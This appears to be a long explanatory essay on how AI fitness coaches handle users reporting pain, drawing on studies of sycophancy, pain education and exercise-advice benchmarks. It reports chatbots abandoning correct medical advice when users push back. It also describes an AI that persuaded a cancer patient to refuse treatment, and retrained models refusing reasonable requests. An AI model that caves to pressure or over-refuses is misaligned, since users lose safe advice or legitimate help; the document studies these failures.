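Other people respond to pain by carrying on, which pain researchers call an endurance response. Some tell themselves to bear it, while others are so absorbed in the activity that they hardly notice the pain. Either way, they can overload a sore tendon or bone before it has recovered. The club runner who set personal bests on a sore Achilles tendon for two years may have been one of them.

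The same reassurance can help one user and harm another. Hearing that "moving with a little pain is often fine" may get a man with a sore knee exercising again, but a woman with a race in six weeks may take it as permission to run on a stress fracture.

A coach can't tell from pain scores whether a user tends to avoid activity or push through pain. *Avoidance and Endurance Responses to Pain Before and with Advanced Chronification* surveyed a small group of patients and found that neither response was related to how long they had been in pain or how severe it was. More disabled patients showed more avoidance, but none of the factors tested predicted endurance. The paper suggests that both responses may be lasting traits, although a single survey can't show whether they change over time.

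To learn how a user responds to pain, a coach can ask, "What did you do the last time something hurt?" and check the training log. A user who does less than the adjusted plan after reporting pain may need reassurance and a small first step, while one who does more needs a firm limit and a reason to respect it.

### Streaks, reminders and constant praise

Streaks give users a reason to exercise even when they are in pain. A runner with shin pain has more to lose by resting on day 60 of a streak than on day 3. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) found in a series of experiments that people were less likely to continue an activity when an app or log highlighted a broken streak. A runner could therefore aggravate an injury to protect her streak, then give up running after she loses it. How often this happens to injured users is unknown. Counting advised rest towards the streak, as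 suggested earlier, should reduce both problems.

Reminders are worth keeping. In Jörke and colleagues' study of Bloom, people with and without the chatbot most often credited their weekly plans, the lock-screen flower and the notifications with keeping them on track. But the wording has to suit someone who has been advised to rest. Gear Patrol describes a screenshot of WHOOP, a fitness tracker with a built-in chatbot, asking a user whether they were skipping their workout again. Such a message could easily make someone with an injured knee feel guilty and train anyway.

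Feedback about performance can also discourage people. Loerakker and colleagues (2025), in *Give and Take*, gave 36 people in Europe a WHOOP tracker for two weeks and switched on its chatbot, WHOOP Coach, for one of those weeks. Most were underwhelmed, and they often called the replies generic. One woman read in the morning that she had a sleep debt and would not be at top performance. She said this made her feel she was doing badly and reduced her motivation. Another user distrusted the coach because he thought AI put a positive spin on things to avoid demotivating people.

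Other participants found WHOOP Coach useful. One woman asked how to reach her daily "strain" target of 12 and learned that a 40-minute run would take her to 9.8. That answer is convenient for a healthy person, but it would give someone with a sore shin a reason to run just to get closer to an arbitrary number. The study was not about pain, and the researchers recruited some of the participants through their own contacts.

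Constant praise has drawbacks. *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 297 Reddit threads about the AI summaries that Strava attaches to workouts. The summaries tended to be upbeat whatever had happened. One person who couldn't run after shoulder surgery received praise for "crushing" a pace that reflected limited mobility. Another wrote that because the feedback was always positive, "it is meaningless". But some users who got little attention from other people on Strava liked the encouragement. Reddit threads can't show how common either view is, since satisfied users have less reason to post.

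A coach can often avoid dismissing pain by praising the user's decision instead of their performance. If a runner cuts a session short because her shin hurts, "You stopped when it started to hurt, which was the plan" is true and useful, while "Great pace today!" would teach her that pace matters more than stopping when she's in pain.

A plan can also motivate people without shaming them. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) compared generic plans with plans built on projections from a person's own wearable data. Evaluators judged that 75.5% of the personalised plans and 28.6% of the generic ones gave a compelling reason to change without fear or shame. They also predicted that people would stick to the personalised plans longer, but the study did not measure this.

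### Asking before advising

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing, instead of telling him why he should. Bloom's chatbot imitates it in two steps. One prompt chooses a conversational strategy, such as an open question or a reflection of what the user said, and a second prompt writes the reply. For the man with the sore knee, the main strategies could produce replies like these:

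| Strategy | What the coach could write | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What worries you most about your knee?" | Finds out whether he fears damage or fears missing a session |
| Reflection | "You've put in five weeks, and you don't want to lose that." | Shows that the coach has taken in his goal |
| Affirmation | "You told me before the session, so we can still change it." | Encourages him to report pain early |
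| Advice with permission | "Would you like two ways to train your legs today?" | Leaves him a choice |

Asking permission before giving advice works when all the options are safe, but not when the user needs to stop exercising. A coach shouldn't ask a user with chest pain whether he would like advice about it. When a coach reflects back what a user says, it also has to avoid agreeing by default, because language models already tend to give in to what users want.

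Self-determination theory helps explain why this style might work. According to the theory, people are more likely to keep doing something that meets three needs: autonomy (having a choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). An injury can threaten all three if the user has no say in how his plan changes, can't lift what he lifted last month and misses his usual class.

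Feeling capable may matter especially when movement hurts. *Fear of movement and competence frustration mediate the relationship between pain catastrophising* surveyed people with axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease that mainly affects the spine. Fear of movement and feeling incapable statistically accounted for part of the link between alarming thoughts about pain and poorer physical function. Because this was a single survey, it can't show which of these came first. Even so, a coach has good reason to give an injured user a session they can finish. Finishing half an hour on an exercise bike is probably better for the user's confidence than abandoning a squat session after one set.

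The best evidence on motivational interviewing concerns how active people become rather than how much of a set plan they complete. *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes in adults* (Zhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) pooled 97 randomised trials with 27,811 adults. Programmes that included motivational interviewing raised total activity by 0.45 standard deviations, or about 1,300 steps a day, compared with the control groups, though the certainty of the evidence was low. The reviewers found no clear advantage over other programmes of similar intensity, and no evidence of a benefit after a year. Some of the gain may therefore come from regular contact with a supportive person, which a chatbot may or may not replace.

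### Explaining pain alongside exercise

Pain education teaches people that pain depends on the nervous system, stress and expectations as well as on tissue. Clinicians usually combine it with exercise. They hope people who understand their pain will be less afraid to move.

*Is the combination of exercise therapy and health education more effective* pooled three trials for each outcome in people with back pain, and found that exercise combined with health education reduced pain by 0.75 standard deviations more than usual care, and disability by 0.24. The pain estimate is uncertain because the trials disagreed widely, and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.41. In one trial of 342 people, fear of movement also fell by 3.3 points more in the group that had exercise and education. But the usual care groups didn't get the exercise programme either, so we can't tell from these figures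 how much the education added.

An earlier back pain trial has the same limitation. Post, Rio and colleagues (2020) used its results to plan their own study, *Effect of Pain Education and Exercise on Pain and Function*. They give the benefit as 0.75 points of pain out of 10, averaged over two measurements. If the groups started with equal pain, they differed by about 1.5 points at the end, which many patients would notice.

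Post and colleagues designed a better test in people with Achilles tendinopathy. Everyone did the same progressive tendon exercises and had six or seven sessions with a physical therapist. Half learned how pain works and why gradual loading is safe, while the other half learned about the tendon's anatomy and pathology. Chimenti, Post and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among the 66 participants, pain during heel raises fell by about 3 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Fear of movement also fell.

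Learning about tendon pathology did not hold people back when a therapist was also helping them to load the tendon, which suggests that a coach need not choose between good and bad explanations of pain. The exercise and the contact with the therapist probably mattered more than the explanation. But the same explanation may not be harmless in an app that only tells people their tendon is degenerating.

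A coach can include a short explanation, which takes the user very little time. "Some soreness while you ride doesn't have to mean you're harming your knee, and we'll check it again tomorrow" is enough. The coach should first ask about warning signs, because this reassurance could be false for someone with a bone stress injury.

### What happened in Bloom's field study

Jörke and colleagues tested Bloom for four weeks on 54 people with low or moderate activity levels. They randomly assigned 26 to the full app and 28 to a version that kept the plans, garden display and scheduled reminders but had no language model.

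| Measure | With language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share meeting the guideline of 150 minutes a week, before and during the study | 31%, then 74% | 41%, then 71% |
| Planned exercise completed | 87% | 83% |
| Change in belief that their own activity benefits their health (5-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Change in enjoyment of exercise (5-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Change in confidence about keeping up exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |

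Activity rose in both groups, by an average of about 1,700 steps a day. The rise was about 700 steps smaller with the language model, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1,500 fewer steps to 150 more, so the study can't show which version works better. Some of the overall increase may not have come from the app. Participants had volunteered, they received $126 to $250, and the researchers compared May and June with the three months before, when the weather may have been worse.

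Jörke and colleagues report that users of the language model enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. The survey gives little support for the first claim, because enjoyment rose by almost the same amount in both groups and the researchers did not test the difference. The second claim comes from interviews, in which one woman said that a bad day was fine because she had another day, and another participant said that rescheduling a workout felt better than missing it. These comments are encouraging, though people may speak more favorably when they talk to the team that built the app.

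The study did not test how the coach responds to pain, but a few interviews are relevant. A participant with foot problems liked being able to build a plan around what they could do, and one recovering from a car accident said the chatbot made it acceptable to do only part of a session. Another participant complained that it was "overprotective" and kept suggesting they do less. A coach that always accommodates could make it easier for someone who is afraid of movement to avoid it.

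### Four replies to the same sore knee

Suppose the man with the sore knee is in the fifth week of a strength plan and on day 34 of a streak. He writes that his knee hurts 4 out of 10 when he squats and asks what to do about today's leg session. The pain began a week ago without an accident, it is at the front of the knee, and it isn't getting worse. He has no swelling, walks normally and can bend the knee fully, and it has never locked or given way. The coach could answer in at least four ways:

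| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Pushing on | "A bit of pain means you're getting stronger. Day 34, don't break the chain!" |
| Alarm | "Stop at once. Squatting on a painful knee can destroy the cartilage for good." |
| Bare disclaimer | "I can't give medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional before continuing." |
| Acknowledgement with an adjusted session | "Thanks for telling me before you started. You can still train today, but let's leave out the deep squats. Would you rather stand up from a high chair for three sets, or ride the bike gently? Keep the pain at 2 or below. Either one counts towards your streak. I'll check in tomorrow, and if it still hurts in a week, have a physiotherapist look at it. If it swells, locks or gives way, stop and get it seen sooner." |

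The first reply is wrong about pain, since soreness is not a measure of progress. It also uses the streak as a reason to keep exercising despite the symptom. The trials of painful exercise don't support the reply either, because their participants had a diagnosis, a pain limit and usually a clinician, and this man has none of these.

The second reply makes a claim about his cartilage that nobody has checked. If he tends to fear pain, it gives him a reason to avoid stairs and walking as well as squats. The injection experiment suggests that it could also make his next squat hurt more. It is hard to say how likely this is, because no study has followed people after a single alarming message from an app. But the reply is no safer than a calm instruction to leave out deep squats.

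The disclaimer is true and not frightening, but it leaves him to work out what the pain means and what to do today. He might do the full session still on his screen or stop training until he can get an appointment, and neither is sensible for a mild problem without warning signs.

The last reply fits the evidence best, though some parts of it have stronger support than others. The chair and the bike reduce the load on the knee, and the pain limit of 2 is the one suggested earlier for people without a diagnosis. Offering a choice follows motivational interviewing and self-determination theory, which clinicians and other human counsellors have mostly tested in people without a new injury. Counting either session towards the streak removes a reason to ignore the pain. No trial has compared these four replies, whether given by a human or an AI coach.

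The last reply is also the longest. Some of Bloom's users complained that its chatbot wrote too much, but the chatbot seemed less empathetic when the developers shortened its replies in early experiments. A coach could offer the choice of session first and send the advice about the coming week after the user picks one.

The coach's message the next morning may matter as much. If his knee is no worse, the coach can say, "You did all three sets and it settled overnight, so let's try a slightly lower chair on Thursday." He then learns from experience that he can bend the knee under load, which he would not have discovered by avoiding the movement. If the knee is worse, the coach can reduce the session again without suggesting that he has failed.

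## When the user wants permission to continue

On Wednesday a runner writes to an AI coach, "My shin hurts. It's just soreness, right? My race is on Sunday." He has made clear which answer he wants. If the coach agrees, he will be pleased, but he may race on a bone stress injury.

### Why a model tends to say yes

Part of the reason is that companies train language models partly on human ratings, so the models learn to write answers people prefer, and people tend to like agreement. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* points out that assuming the user is right makes an answer seem more helpful. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, models trained this way learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. "You've worked hard for this race" is support, but adding "So you should be fine on Sunday" is endorsement. A rater who knows nothing about the shin may like both.

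The wording of the question adds to the problem because the runner has supplied his own diagnosis and left out anything that might contradict it, such as where the pain is. If the coach hesitates, the runner can push back, perhaps by saying he ran through the same pain last year. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, which is a concern for a coach that talks to the same person for months.

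Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate a coach that agrees with users. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 11 models that gave advice on personal conflicts. The models approved of users' behaviour 49 percentage points more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a flattering model trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A company that judges its coach by ratings and return visits could therefore mistake sycophancy for quality.

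Even a friendly tone can be risky. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used instructions such as "Be warm, validating and supportive" to make an assistant sycophantic, and similar wording could easily appear in a fitness app's prompt. The strongest version told the model to back down whenever the user pushed back.

OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to The Verge. Developers have since begun to measure sycophancy and train against it. Using a classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic reports that after a change to the training data, Claude Opus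 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and improved in other areas too. Anthropic was testing its own models, and these figures don't show how Claude responds to an injured runner.

### Models that know the right answer and drop it

A model can be sycophantic even when it has the relevant knowledge. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. A similar request would be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. The most resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused only 21. These models are now old, and judging a sore shin is less clear-cut than matching drug names.

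A trial presented at the European Respiratory Society's 2026 congress comes closer to the runner's message. Deeban Ratneswaran and colleagues created seven fictional patients who had signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and who all needed a referral. The team ran 700 conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. In half of them, the patient cooperated. In the other half, the same patient, with the same medical facts, played down the symptoms and resisted seeing a specialist.

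The chatbots recommended a specialist in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients but maintained that advice in only 225 of the 350 with reluctant ones, according to the trade magazine RT. They did worst in the most dangerous cases, maintaining the advice in 22% of conversations about a textbook severe case and 32% of those about a man who had fallen asleep at the wheel. epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (2026) adds that the best chatbot maintained its advice in 85.7% of conversations with reluctant patients and the worst in 55.7%. It also reports that the chatbots never overestimated the risk, but every patient needed a referral, so they had little opportunity to.

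### Which kinds of pressure work

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations about medicines, self-care and symptoms. In each conversation, the user states an unsafe belief and then defends it in four different ways. The middle column shows how an injured runner might phrase each message.

| Kind of message | From an injured runner | Answers that supported the unsafe belief |
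|---|---|---|
| First question | "It's just soreness, right?" | 5.9% |
| Personal experience | "I ran through this last year." | 58.5% |
| Other people's opinions | "Everyone at my club says it's fine." | 39.0% |
| Outside evidence | "I saw a video that says to keep running." | 73.4% |
| Direct demand | "Stop dodging and just say I can race." | 75.7% |

So the leading question alone did little harm, and most of the failures came after the user pushed back. The figure for other people's opinions is lower, but a further 46.3% of those answers were too vague to count as either safe or unsafe, so it doesn't show a real recovery. The messages came in a fixed order, so the table can't separate the effect of each kind of pressure from the effect of its place in the conversation. When Joy and Farhan shuffled the order for six models, five did somewhat better, but most still failed often.

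GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 21.9%, but half of its conversations included at least one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate was 66.1%. Across all the models, performance was worse in conversations about symptoms than in those about medicines or self-care, which is a concern for a coach that has to respond to pain.

Other research gives much lower rates. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 factual medical questions. The models accepted a false claim in 2.5% of cases when the user included it in the first question and in 7.0% when the user raised it after a correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to only 0.4% of these later challenges but gave unsafe answers 34.9% of the time in MedPRESS. Ping and colleagues asked about textbook facts and challenged the model once, while Joy and Farhan asked whether people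 could do something risky and kept pushing. A runner who wants to race is more like the users in MedPRESS. Ping and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the answers, including its own, although its grades agreed well with human ones.

After a model had answered correctly, its odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high with a user who claimed to be a physician as with a layperson. A coach can't check such a claim, and even a doctor can misjudge her own injury.

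Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are free to use. Nine models read 1,391 cases and ranked the likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then argued for a different diagnosis for three turns without adding any medical facts, so the model had no good reason to switch.

On average, the models adopted the patient's incorrect diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the incorrect diagnosis closely resembled the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. When the patient disagreed without suggesting an alternative, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. Not all of those changes were due to the disagreement, because some models also changed their diagnosis when the patient only asked practical questions. The researchers had also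 turned off the models' extended reasoning. Even so, a runner may be able to change a coach's advice just by writing "Are you sure? That doesn't sound right."

### Permission with a warning attached

A sycophantic answer can sound careful while still giving the user permission to continue. If a runner with sore shins asks whether he can race, the coach might write, "I can't diagnose this, and you should see a doctor if it gets worse. That said, plenty of runners race with sore shins, so warm up well and listen to your body."

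Joy and Farhan counted such answers as unsafe, and found many that included warnings or advice to see a professional but still told the user how to go ahead. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a similar problem: 18.78% of responses passed as refusals but still scored high for sycophancy. A safety filter that only checks for a warning would let these answers through. A developer should instead check what the user would do on Sunday if they followed the advice.

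### When the user is afraid

Sycophancy can also make a coach too cautious. Suppose a woman writes two days after her first squats, "I can hardly sit down. I've torn something, haven't I?" Both thighs ache, but she can bend her knees fully and has no swelling, weakness or dark urine. This is ordinary soreness. A coach that goes along with her guess may say she is right to worry, describe muscle tears and tell her to rest until a doctor has seen her. That reply looks responsible, but it gives her a new reason to avoid squats.

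*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes the same pattern in people with irrational fears. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, a model may treat the threat as real, list unlikely possibilities and offer reassurance. The person then loses a chance to learn that the fear was unfounded. The paper is a clinical argument rather than an experiment, and most users who report sore thighs don't have an anxiety disorder.

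Agreeing with a user's fear can also keep them from getting care. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whom an AI convinced that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused treatment even after two doctors contradicted the AI, and by the time he agreed to it, it was too late. In their experiment, patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing were the most persuasive, and the models adopted their diagnosis 43.0% of the time.

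With the woman who did the squats, the coach should take her worry seriously without accepting her conclusion. It can ask about warning signs, explain that soreness often peaks on the second day, suggest an easy walk, and set a date to check in again. If she asks for reassurance an hour later and nothing has changed, it can remind her of that date instead of looking for new dangers. If she reports dark urine, it should tell her to get urgent care. Developers can test for this kind of sycophancy by describing the same symptoms in a hopeful tone and a frightened one and checking that the advice is the same.

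### An adult may decide to race injured

A coach can be honest with the runner about the risk and still let him decide whether to accept it. Wanting to race doesn't make his shin safe to race on. The coach can respect his decision by saying "It's your choice," but it can't honestly say "You'll be fine" because it doesn't know that.

The clinicians in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), which examined how chatbots handle strained conversations with clients, made a similar distinction. Some thought agreement could help, for example when it supported accountability, while others warned that constant agreement never challenges a person's thinking. They were not discussing sport, but a coach can likewise acknowledge the user's six months of training and then disagree with the plan for Sunday.

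The coach should state the risk to the runner plainly, such as, "Pain on the bone that starts earlier each run can be a stress injury, and racing on it could turn weeks off into months." It should do this only once unless he asks again or the facts change, because repeated warnings add no new information and he may stop reading them. What else the coach should do depends on what could go wrong.

| Situation | Advice about the race | If the user decides to race anyway |
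|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed tendon problem, pain within the agreed limit | Racing is possible but may cause a flare-up | Set an easier pace and plan a lighter week afterwards |
| Possible bone stress injury in a lower-risk part of the shin | Don't race until someone has examined it | Write no race plan, but explain when to drop out |
| Possible bone stress injury in the groin or the front of the shin | Don't start, because the bone could break completely | Offer no racing tips, and keep pressing for an urgent examination |
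| Chest pressure, fainting during exercise or confusion | Stop all exercise and get urgent help | Refuse to discuss pacing, and repeat the emergency advice |

In the second case, the coach could tell him not to take painkillers before the race, since they would hide the pain that should make him stop. It could also tell him to arrange a lift home and to drop out if he starts to limp or the pain gets worse. The coach should keep its block on training runs and shouldn't schedule the race, though he is free to run it.

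There are good arguments for a stricter line. Nobody has examined the leg, so he can't really weigh the risk. Advice about when to drop out may also sound like approval, however carefully the coach words it. And he is deciding four days before a race he has spent months preparing for, when he is probably least able to imagine an autumn on crutches.

One argument for a less strict response is that sport always involves some risk and the runner may well race whatever the coach says. If he races after the coach has refused to discuss it, he won't know when to stop, and he may not mention pain next time. The coach could also be wrong to advise withdrawing. If 30% of people with his symptoms had a bone stress injury, 70% of those who withdrew would miss their race for something milder.

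The table uses the looser argument when the injury would probably heal and the stricter one when the harm could be permanent or fatal. Cases in between require a value judgement, and developers should expect reasonable people to disagree with theirs. If the user is under 18, the coach should follow the stricter argument and involve a parent.

### Users who feel unable to stop

The argument from free choice is weaker for someone who exercises compulsively. Such a person may train through injury or illness, feel intense guilt or anxiety after missing a session, hide workouts, or exercise to make up for eating. Some have an eating disorder. Many committed athletes also train hard and hate resting, so the amount of exercise is a poor sign of compulsion. A coach can learn more by asking, "What is it like for you when you can't train?"

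Some advice that suits other injured users can harm compulsive exercisers. If the coach suggests cycling instead of running, they may ride for three hours a day. The coach should limit the total amount of exercise as well as the type, and turn off calorie targets and streaks. It should also avoid bargaining over each session, because a coach that concedes a little whenever the user pleads will end up approving most of the original plan.

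The coach can't diagnose compulsive exercise, but it can mention what it has noticed without accusing the user: "You've trained on all ten days since your shin started hurting, and you told me rest days make you panic. A doctor or an eating disorder specialist can help with that." Fainting, rapid weight loss or missed periods make a medical assessment more urgent.

These suggestions are based on general clinical practice because none of the experiments above included such users. Developers test for related problems. The mental health tests in one of Anthropic's model reports have separate sections for self-harm and disordered eating, but no section for compulsive exercise.

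### A conversation in four messages

Changing an answer is not always sycophantic. SycEval, an earlier test of chatbots summarised by the United Nations University (UNU), distinguishes correcting a wrong answer after the user objects from abandoning a right one. A coach needs to correct its mistakes without giving up sound advice, so it has to separate the facts in each message from the pressure to change its answer.

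The runner's first message, sent on Wednesday, is "My shin hurts. It's just soreness, right? My race is on Sunday." The coach doesn't know enough to agree or disagree, so it replies that soreness is possible. It asks about emergency signs first, then when the pain began, whether he can cover the painful area with a fingertip, and whether the pain starts earlier with each run.

He answers, "No emergency stuff. Two weeks, one spot on the inside of the bone, and it comes on sooner each run. But I had exactly this last year and ran through it." The new details point to a bone stress injury. Last year's pain, which he offers as reassurance, may be a reason for more concern, because an earlier stress fracture greatly raises the risk of another. The coach advises him not to run until someone has examined the shin, explains the risk, and asks whether anyone diagnosed last year's pain. It also suggests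 asking the organisers whether he can defer his entry.

His third message is, "Nobody diagnosed it. My whole club says it's shin splints, and another chatbot agrees. You're just covering yourself." He has answered the question, but an undiagnosed episode doesn't rule out an earlier stress fracture. The rest of the message adds no new information about his leg, because his clubmates haven't examined it and he may have told the other chatbot only that his shin was sore. The coach can accept that shin splints are possible and that the advice is frustrating, but it keeps its recommendation and offers to help him find a physiotherapist before Sunday.

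The coach's response to his fourth message should depend on whether it contains new information about the risk. If he writes, "I've paid for the hotel and I'm running," the risk hasn't changed. The coach should tell him that the choice is his, repeat its advice not to race, and explain when to drop out. If he writes, "I saw a sports doctor today. The MRI showed no bone injury and she's happy for me to race," the coach should change its advice. It can ask what limits the doctor set and plan around them.

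"My doctor friend thinks it's fine" wouldn't be enough. The coach should ask whether the friend examined the leg and knew that the pain was getting worse. Even a clear X-ray wouldn't rule out an injury this early. The coach couldn't tell if the runner invented an examination, so it can only ask for specifics and record his answer.

| What the user adds | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| Pain when walking, or pain at night | Yes, he needs an examination sooner |
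| An examination by a clinician who knew the full history | Yes, follow the clinician's limits |
| "Actually, it's more in the muscle," just after hearing the advice | Not yet, ask which description is right |
| Months of training, money spent or a charity target | No, but help him defer or find another race |
| An article, a video or another chatbot's opinion | No, unless it leads to a new fact about his leg |
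| Anger, or a threat to delete the app | No |

### What reduces sycophancy

Several remedies have measured effects, though researchers tested them on medical questions and not on pain during exercise.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of illogical requests (Chen and colleagues) | Illogical requests refused | 12% | 100% |
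| Medical training of a Gemma model (Manoranjan and colleagues) | Leading diagnosis changed under pressure | 79.2% | 48.3% |
| Telling GPT-4o that it may refuse and should recall the facts first (Chen and colleagues) | Illogical requests refused | 0% | 94% |
| Telling 20 models to ignore the user's opinions (Joy and Farhan) | Unsafe answers | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Giving five models the correct answer in advance (Ping and colleagues) | False claims accepted after pushback | 7.8% | 6.3% |

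Training led to the highest refusal rate, but it also made the models refuse reasonable requests. When Chen and colleagues gave the retrained models 20 such requests, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and a Llama model with 12. Chen and colleagues considered this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. In a fitness coach, refusing a quarter of reasonable requests would be a serious fault, since users with ordinary soreness would miss sessions for no reason.

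Instructions are easy to add, but they help less reliably. Joy and Farhan instructed models to "ignore additional comments, opinions, or corrections" from the user about the medical question. An AI coach that followed this instruction literally might ignore a runner who adds that he fainted. A better instruction would let the coach change its advice only when it can name the new fact that justifies the change, though this wording is untested.

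Having the model reason at length before it answers gave mixed results. GPT-OSS-20B took 1.8 more messages on average to give in, while Phi-4-Mini took 0.4 fewer. Warning the user is probably not enough either. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a study in which labels about sycophancy changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

None of these experiments measured whether asking questions before judging reduces sycophancy. It should help, because a coach that has established that the pain is on the bone has a specific reason to hold its position, which a coach that guessed "probably soreness" lacks.

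A stop rule in ordinary code is the only remedy the user can't argue with, but it still depends on what the user reports. A runner who learns that answering "on the bone" kept him out of a race may answer "in the muscle" next time. The software should therefore keep the original answer and leave the block in place until the coach has resolved the contradiction.

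## How current models perform in tests

The experiments on urgency and sycophancy mostly used medical questions. Researchers have also tested language models on exercise advice, and a few of those tests include users in pain. Current models score well on these tests, but the scores don't measure how often a model would tell an injured person to keep training or tell someone who is only sore to stop.

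### MoveBench

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 809 questions about sport and health. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the questions for invented users who resembled a fitness app's customers, and experts reviewed them. There are 310 multiple-choice questions, and the other 499 require a written response, such as a training plan or a comment on a run.

Three judge models score each written answer against a list of criteria, and each can also flag the answer as unsafe. One flag has no effect, but two or more reduce the score to zero. One example of unsafe advice is "Push through the joint pain—it will strengthen your connective tissue."

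| Model | Several correct choices | Open questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.970 | 0.917 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.954 | 0.900 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.959 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.879 |
| GPT-6 | 0.898 | 0.837 | 0.875 |

All 15 models scored 1.000 on the questions with a single correct choice, so those questions can't separate good coaches from bad ones. In one of them, a user asks about living on coffee, juice and milk to lose 2.5 kg in a week, and only one of the four options advises against crash dieting and pills. Open questions were harder, with scores from 0.812 to 0.917, so recognising good advice on a list is evidently easier than giving it. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on questions with several correct choices but lowest on open questions.

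Li and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of unsafe answers separately, but they don't report how many answers the judges found unsafe. The scores give only an upper limit on that number. If every other answer earned full marks and all questions carried equal points, about 8% of Claude 4.6 Opus's open answers and about 19% of Gemini 4 Argon's could have been set to zero as unsafe. The true figures could be close to zero, because answers lose points for many harmless reasons.

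Even a published count of zero scores would need careful interpretation, because an answer can also score zero for claiming that an exercise will "treat your joint inflammation" or for inventing a body part. Those faults are much less likely to injure anyone than advice to run through worsening pain.

### What earns points

In one of the published examples, a woman with mild joint discomfort asks for a very gentle walk-run session of 6 to 10 minutes. She doesn't say which joint hurts or how badly. Of the 23 points available, 7 are for headings and layout and 3 are for training safety. Estimating the calories she will burn earns one point, the same as giving safety instructions that include when to stop.

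No criterion rewards asking her where it hurts, so a coach that replied, "Which joint is it, and does it hurt when you walk?" would score almost nothing, even though that is probably the best first reply. Training a model to do well on questions like this one would teach it to write a plan before asking what was wrong.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the judge models, three experts scored 30 answers on 300 criteria in total, and a senior expert settled their disagreements to produce final scores. GPT-5.2 came within 0.2 points of the final scores on 62% of the criteria, Claude 4.6 Sonnet on 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 76%. Claude's figure counts 20 criteria with no recorded comparison as disagreements, and would be 69% without them. The individual experts matched the final scores on 81% to 86% of the criteria, but those scores were partly based on their own.

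The judges' scores also changed from run to run. GPT-5.2's ranged from 0.756 to 0.969 over three runs, twice the gap between the best and worst models on the open questions. Combining three judges should reduce some of this variation, but I would not read much into the order of models that finished close together. Li and colleagues warn that the rankings may not be stable.

GPT-5.2 was also both a judge and a candidate. Its ratings made up 30% of the score for every open answer, including its own, and it finished second. A model closely related to the winner, Claude 4.6 Opus, was also among the judges. These overlaps may not have changed the result, since Gemini 4 Argon also had a related model on the panel and came last on the open questions. But a safety test should avoid this doubt by using judges that aren't competing.

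Keep, a Chinese fitness company, led the work with a sports university in Beijing. Its own coaching model was not among the 15 tested, but Keep did grade that model in another report.

### Keepace.ai on chest pain and knee pain

Keepace.ai is Keep's version of the openly available model Qwen3.5-27B, further trained on exercise advice in Chinese. *Keepace.ai* (Wu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model responded to five risky situations. When a user reported chest pain during exercise, the model refused to continue the session, pointed out the warning signs and advised immediate medical assessment. When a user reported acute knee pain after a run, it recommended less load and, if needed, a clinical examination, but did not name an injury.

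Both are good responses, and they are more relevant to a coach than most of MoveBench. But Wu and colleagues only describe the model's behaviour. They give no pass rates, don't report how many times they tried each situation, and mention no failures in their summary. They also keep the full set of prompts secret so that nobody can train a model to pass, which is fair but means outsiders can't repeat the test. The team works for Keep, and two of its sports scientists also helped to create MoveBench.

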